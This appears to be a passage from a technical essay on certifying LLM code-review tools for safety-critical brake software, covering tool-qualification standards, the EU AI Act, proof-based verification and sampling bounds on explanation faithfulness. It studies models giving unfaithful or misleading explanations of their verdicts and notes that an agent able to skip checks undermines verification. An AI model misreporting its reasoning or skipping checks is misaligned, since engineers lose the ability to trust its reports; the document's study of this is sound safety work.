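| Its output becomes part of the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
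| Its results justify skipping other work too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool at TQL-1 must meet 76 objectives, while a tool at TQL-5 must meet only 14. The Forum for Aeronautical Software describes TQL-5 as "a full black box approach" because it requires no evidence about the tool's development.

Suppose the brake controller were part of an aircraft. A review tool that only added findings to a complete human review would need no qualification. If the tool replaced the human review, it would need TQL-5. If the team also used its clean results to skip some tests, it would need TQL-4 for software at level A or B. The required level does not depend on whether the tool explains its results.

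The team could not avoid qualifying the tool by verifying only the defects it reports. The independent check must also confirm the activity that the tool replaces, so somebody has to look for defects in the functions that the tool passed. This limits what explanations can contribute, because the tool usually gives no explanation for a defect it missed.

### Tool confidence in road vehicles

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, bases its requirements for software tools on two judgements. Tool impact is TI1 if a tool malfunction could neither introduce an error into the product nor leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools* defines tool error detection as TD1 if the team has high confidence that something will prevent or detect the malfunction and its wrong output, TD2 if the team has medium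 confidence, and TD3 in all other cases.

Tool impact (TI) and tool error detection (TD) together determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A tool with TI1 or TD1 is at TCL1 and needs no qualification. A tool with TI2 is at TCL2 if it has TD2 and at TCL3 if it has TD3, and both levels require qualification. Most tools have TI2, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, so the TCL usually depends on error detection.

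Siemens points out that the level also depends on how a project uses the tool. The brake-controller tool could be TCL1 in a project where tests and a static analyser cover the same defects, and TCL3 in a project that relies on the tool alone.

The experiment in which programmers recognised only 49% of incorrect assertions suggests that a team would have a weak argument for TD1 if it relied on developers to notice bad explanations when reading the tool's output.

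### Standards and laws written for AI

Standards and laws written for AI pay more attention to transparency, but they do not require evidence that a coding tool's explanations are faithful. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 25059 provides a quality model for them. Le and Le match ISO/IEC 42001 with logs of decisions, approvals and access, and ISO/IEC 25059 with benchmark reports, human evaluations and acceptance criteria. A company could produce all of these without testing whether its tool's explanations are faithful.

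The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The news site Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA treats explainability as telling people what a system is for, what its limits are and how to read its results, with the amount of explanation suited to the setting and the safety risk. An accurate manual could supply much of this information even if the system's explanations of individual outputs were unfaithful.

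The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

A tool that reviews brake software probably falls outside both groups. The amended Act defines a safety component as part of a product or of an AI system, and the review tool is not part of the car. But another new paragraph counts any AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a broader reading might include the tool. Even AI inside the brakes would mostly come under vehicle law, because only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to cars and aircraft.

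Where the high-risk duties apply, Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The article, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, sets no test for whether an explanation matches the model's computation.

### Two arguments for the brake controller

Suppose the team wants to argue that no message from the vehicle's network can make the brake controller write past the end of a buffer. The team has added the line "if (len > sizeof frame) return;" before the call to memcpy. One version of the argument relies on the tool's explanation.

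1. The tool examined every function that copies network data, and reported only on_brake_message.
2. Its explanation was that the function never checked the message's length.
3. The tool therefore reports functions that lack a length check.
4. After the repair, the tool reports nothing.
5. No unchecked copies remain.

Step 3 fails if the explanation is unfaithful. The programmer who added the check probably also deleted the comment "TODO: unsafe", so a tool that depends on the comment would also have stopped reporting the function. That tool would have missed any other unchecked copy without such a comment. Even if the explanation is faithful, step 3 is weak, because the explanation gives the reason for only one verdict and does not show that the tool recognises a missing check everywhere.

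The other version ignores the explanation.

1. A search of the compiled program lists every place where it copies network data.
2. A static analyser shows that the length cannot exceed the buffer's size at any of them.
3. Testers send on_brake_message every length from 0 to 64 bytes, the most that the network driver accepts, and a memory checker finds no invalid write.
4. A proof covers every possible length. If len is more than 8, the function returns before the copy. Otherwise, memcpy writes at most 8 bytes into a buffer of 8.
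5. No unchecked copies remain.

This argument has its own assumptions, such as that the search found every copy and that the analyser is sound, but the team can test them without knowing why the review tool reported anything.

The proof covers only writing past the end of the buffer. A three-byte message passes the new check but fills only part of the buffer, so apply_brake_request may read five uninitialized bytes. The proof is still correct, but someone has to recognize that the safety case also needs a separate claim about short messages.

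### The case for verifying the program instead

A car runs the program but not the tool that reviewed it. A proof that the program cannot write past the buffer holds whether the model found the original defect by reading the code, by reading the comment or by luck. A faithful explanation gives no such guarantee, since a model can accurately report bad reasoning. Testing the model's faithfulness may therefore seem like a lot of work that contributes little to the safety case.

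Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, take this approach with AutoRocq. An LLM proposes the steps of a proof, and Rocq, a program for checking proofs, accepts or rejects them. In one example, 48 of the model's 59 attempted steps failed, but it completed a valid proof in 156.7 seconds. Nobody has to know why the model chose those steps, because Rocq checks the finished proof.

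The main objection to formal proof has been the effort it takes. Tu and colleagues note that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 22 person-years. AutoRocq proved 30.9% of the statements they extracted from a set of benchmark programs, and better models will probably raise that share. Where no proof is available, tests and static analysis can still provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model. For example, *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) used a commercial static analyser to check LLM-written C++ against MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems.

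These checks help only if they run. *Generation and Verification* (2026) presents an assistant for automotive software in which verification is a separate tool that the developer can start directly. The paper argues that a check the AI agent can skip is unreliable.

Direct verification is the better choice wherever engineers can state the property they need and check it with reasonable effort. For example, they can show that a memcpy call stays within its buffer without a faithful explanation from the tool.

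### Judgements that no test can settle

Engineers cannot so easily verify an LLM's judgements in some other uses, such as triage, where it decides which warnings deserve attention. Suppose a static analyser gives 400 warnings, and a model selects 50 for an engineer to read. Nobody checks the other 350, so a wrong dismissal may go unnoticed. Editing the inputs might show that the model dismisses a warning whenever a comment claims the caller has checked the length. The engineer could then reread every warning dismissed near such a comment. Auditing a random sample of dismissals would estimate how often the model is wrong, but might not show where its mistakes are concentrated.

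A model can misinterpret a requirement. If the controller is required to reject malformed messages, for example, the model might take this to mean every message longer than eight bytes. A proof can show that the code rejects those messages, but not that the customer wanted it to. If the model took the limit from an outdated interface document, changing the number there and running the model again could show the engineer which document to correct.

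Hazard analysis identifies what could go wrong, such as a brake request arriving late or twice. Engineers cannot test the controller against a hazard that nobody listed. When a model generates the list for a new car using a retrieved hazard analysis for an older one, engineers can rerun the model without that document and see how much of the list disappears. If most of it does, they should look for missing hazards wherever the new car differs from the old one.

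Faithfulness has a useful but limited role in these examples. A faithful account of the model's reasons can show engineers where to look, but its judgement may still be wrong. For hazard analysis, a second team working independently might find more omissions than any test of the model. In triage, a team with enough time could read all 400 warnings instead.

### What a sample can show

A safety case might include the claim that the tool's explanations are rarely unfaithful. Suppose an engineer tests n explanations, chosen independently, and finds no unfaithful ones. If the true rate of unfaithful explanations is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

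(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. If the true rate were above the bound, a sample with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Explanations tested, none unfaithful | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
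| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A bound of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 samples. If one sampled explanation is unfaithful, the engineer needs about 4,740 samples for the same bound. At a rate of one in a thousand, a tool that writes 10,000 explanations would still produce about ten unfaithful ones.

Current models may be far from this standard. Even the best model that Mayne and colleagues list gave highly misleading explanations about 6% of the time. At that rate, a sample of 49 explanations would include at least one of these 95% of the time. None of the questions were about code, so the rate for code review could be quite different.

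The calculation also assumes that the engineer recognises every unfaithful explanation. If a judge catches only a share s of them, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(s · n)

For example, the detector MetaReJ found 64% of incorrect explanations. If a judge found the same share of unfaithful explanations, the bound calculated from 3,000 samples would rise to about 1.6 in a thousand. In practice s is unknown, because researchers rarely have explanations they know are unfaithful. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of faithful explanations would also raise about 30 false alarms in 3,000, and the engineer would have to investigate each one before claiming that the sample was clean.

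The bound applies only to the model version, prompt and document collection that the engineer tested, so a model update can make it obsolete. If the supplier updates the model every month, repeating the full test would take 36,000 samples a year. For conventional aviation tools qualified under the older standard DO-178B, the FAA similarly calls for an impact analysis whenever the tool or its operating environment changes. A small change to a conventional tool may affect only a few functions, but retraining a model could change its behaviour anywhere.

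An unrepresentative sample weakens the bound in another way. Suppose only 1% of the 3,000 sampled functions, about 30, contain a misleading comment. A clean result then bounds the rate in that group at 9.5%, not 0.1%. An engineer concerned about misleading comments should sample those functions separately and in larger numbers.

The samples may also depend on one another. If the 3,000 functions came from 100 templates and every copy of a template produced the same result, there would be only 100 independent results, and the upper bound would be about 3%.

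The same effort might be better spent measuring missed defects. The team could plant 3,000 defects in realistic code and count how many the tool finds. If it finds all of them, the upper bound on its miss rate for such defects is about one in a thousand. This measures the risk directly, and scoring is easier because the testers know where each defect is.

Because planted defects may differ from real ones, the safety case has to assume that the result applies beyond the sample. Causal tests of faithfulness could support that assumption. If changing the length check alters the tool's verdict and changing the comments does not, the team has some reason to expect similar results on functions with different comments. The safety case would still rest mainly on the number of defects found.

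### Access and cost

Most users of commercial models cannot read or change activations, but they can usually edit the input or remove a retrieved document. Mayne and colleagues tested proprietary and open-weight models without using their activations.

The table estimates how many model runs each method would need. It assumes 50 runs on each of three versions of the code, ContextCite's 32 runs per answer, and, for patching, a 500-token prompt in a 32-layer model. The figure for causal probing covers an unedited run, three edits to suspected causes and one control edit.

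| Method | Access needed | Runs per explanation | Runs for 3,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the code and repeat the review | Inputs and outputs | 150 | 450,000 |
| Have five models predict the answer to a changed input | Inputs and outputs | 12 | 36,000 |
| Remove random selections of sources (ContextCite) | Inputs and token probabilities | 32 | 96,000 |
| Causal probing, with the probes already trained | Activations | 5 | 15,000 |
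| Patch every token at every layer | Activations | 16,000 | 48 million |

Repeating a review takes more computation than a ContextCite run because the model has to generate a full report rather than only score existing text. If a supplier does not provide token probabilities, the engineer has to estimate them by repeating the review many times.

Causal probing appears to take little work in the table because the count leaves out the preparation. The brake-controller test needs eight labelled versions of each training function, trained probes, and checks of completeness and selectivity. The engineer may have to repeat much of this work after an update to the model. Input edits need less preparation, but somebody must still write a valid length check for each function.

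A team that needs activations could build its tool on an open-weight model, or the supplier could run the tests and share the results, although the team would have to trust the supplier's work. The amended AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the technical access that the provider needs to comply. This requirement would help with activations only if the provider could show that compliance required them, and it may not cover a code-review tool.

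### Deployed and certified tools

Le and Le describe three deployments, none of which used either remedy. A trial at Nokia used SHAP scores to explain predicted test failures in 5G software. A medical-imaging project recorded where its data and models came from, and a maritime project combined similar records with anomaly monitoring. Such records could support a provenance check, but Le and Le do not report that either project tested whether a document influenced an explanation.

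Le and Le's closest example of certification is BabyFM, a health-monitoring system whose evaluation they list as European CE certification. Its developers used SHAP explanations as part of the compliance evidence. But the system does not use a language model, and Le and Le rate the faithfulness of its explanations as only partly validated. They give no example of a certified coding tool that relied on causal probing or retrieval-aware verification. Their search covered work up to 2025, so there may be later or unpublished uses.

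Research on these checks is also at an early stage for use in a safety case. Lin and colleagues grade evidence about LLM tools on four levels: illustrative examples, controlled benchmarks, tests on real projects, and long-term use. Published experiments that intervene on the activations of code models reach the second level at most. Evidence at that level supports comparisons under the conditions of the experiment, but it does not establish that a review tool is reliable in a working brake project.

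Lin and colleagues also ask for more evidence as a tool gains authority. A tool that only explains code needs less evidence than one that can change a shared project. If the brake-controller tool began to repair defects as well as report them, evidence about its explanations would not be enough to justify letting it change code. The team would also need to restrict the tool's access, log its actions, require approval for its changes and be able to reverse them.
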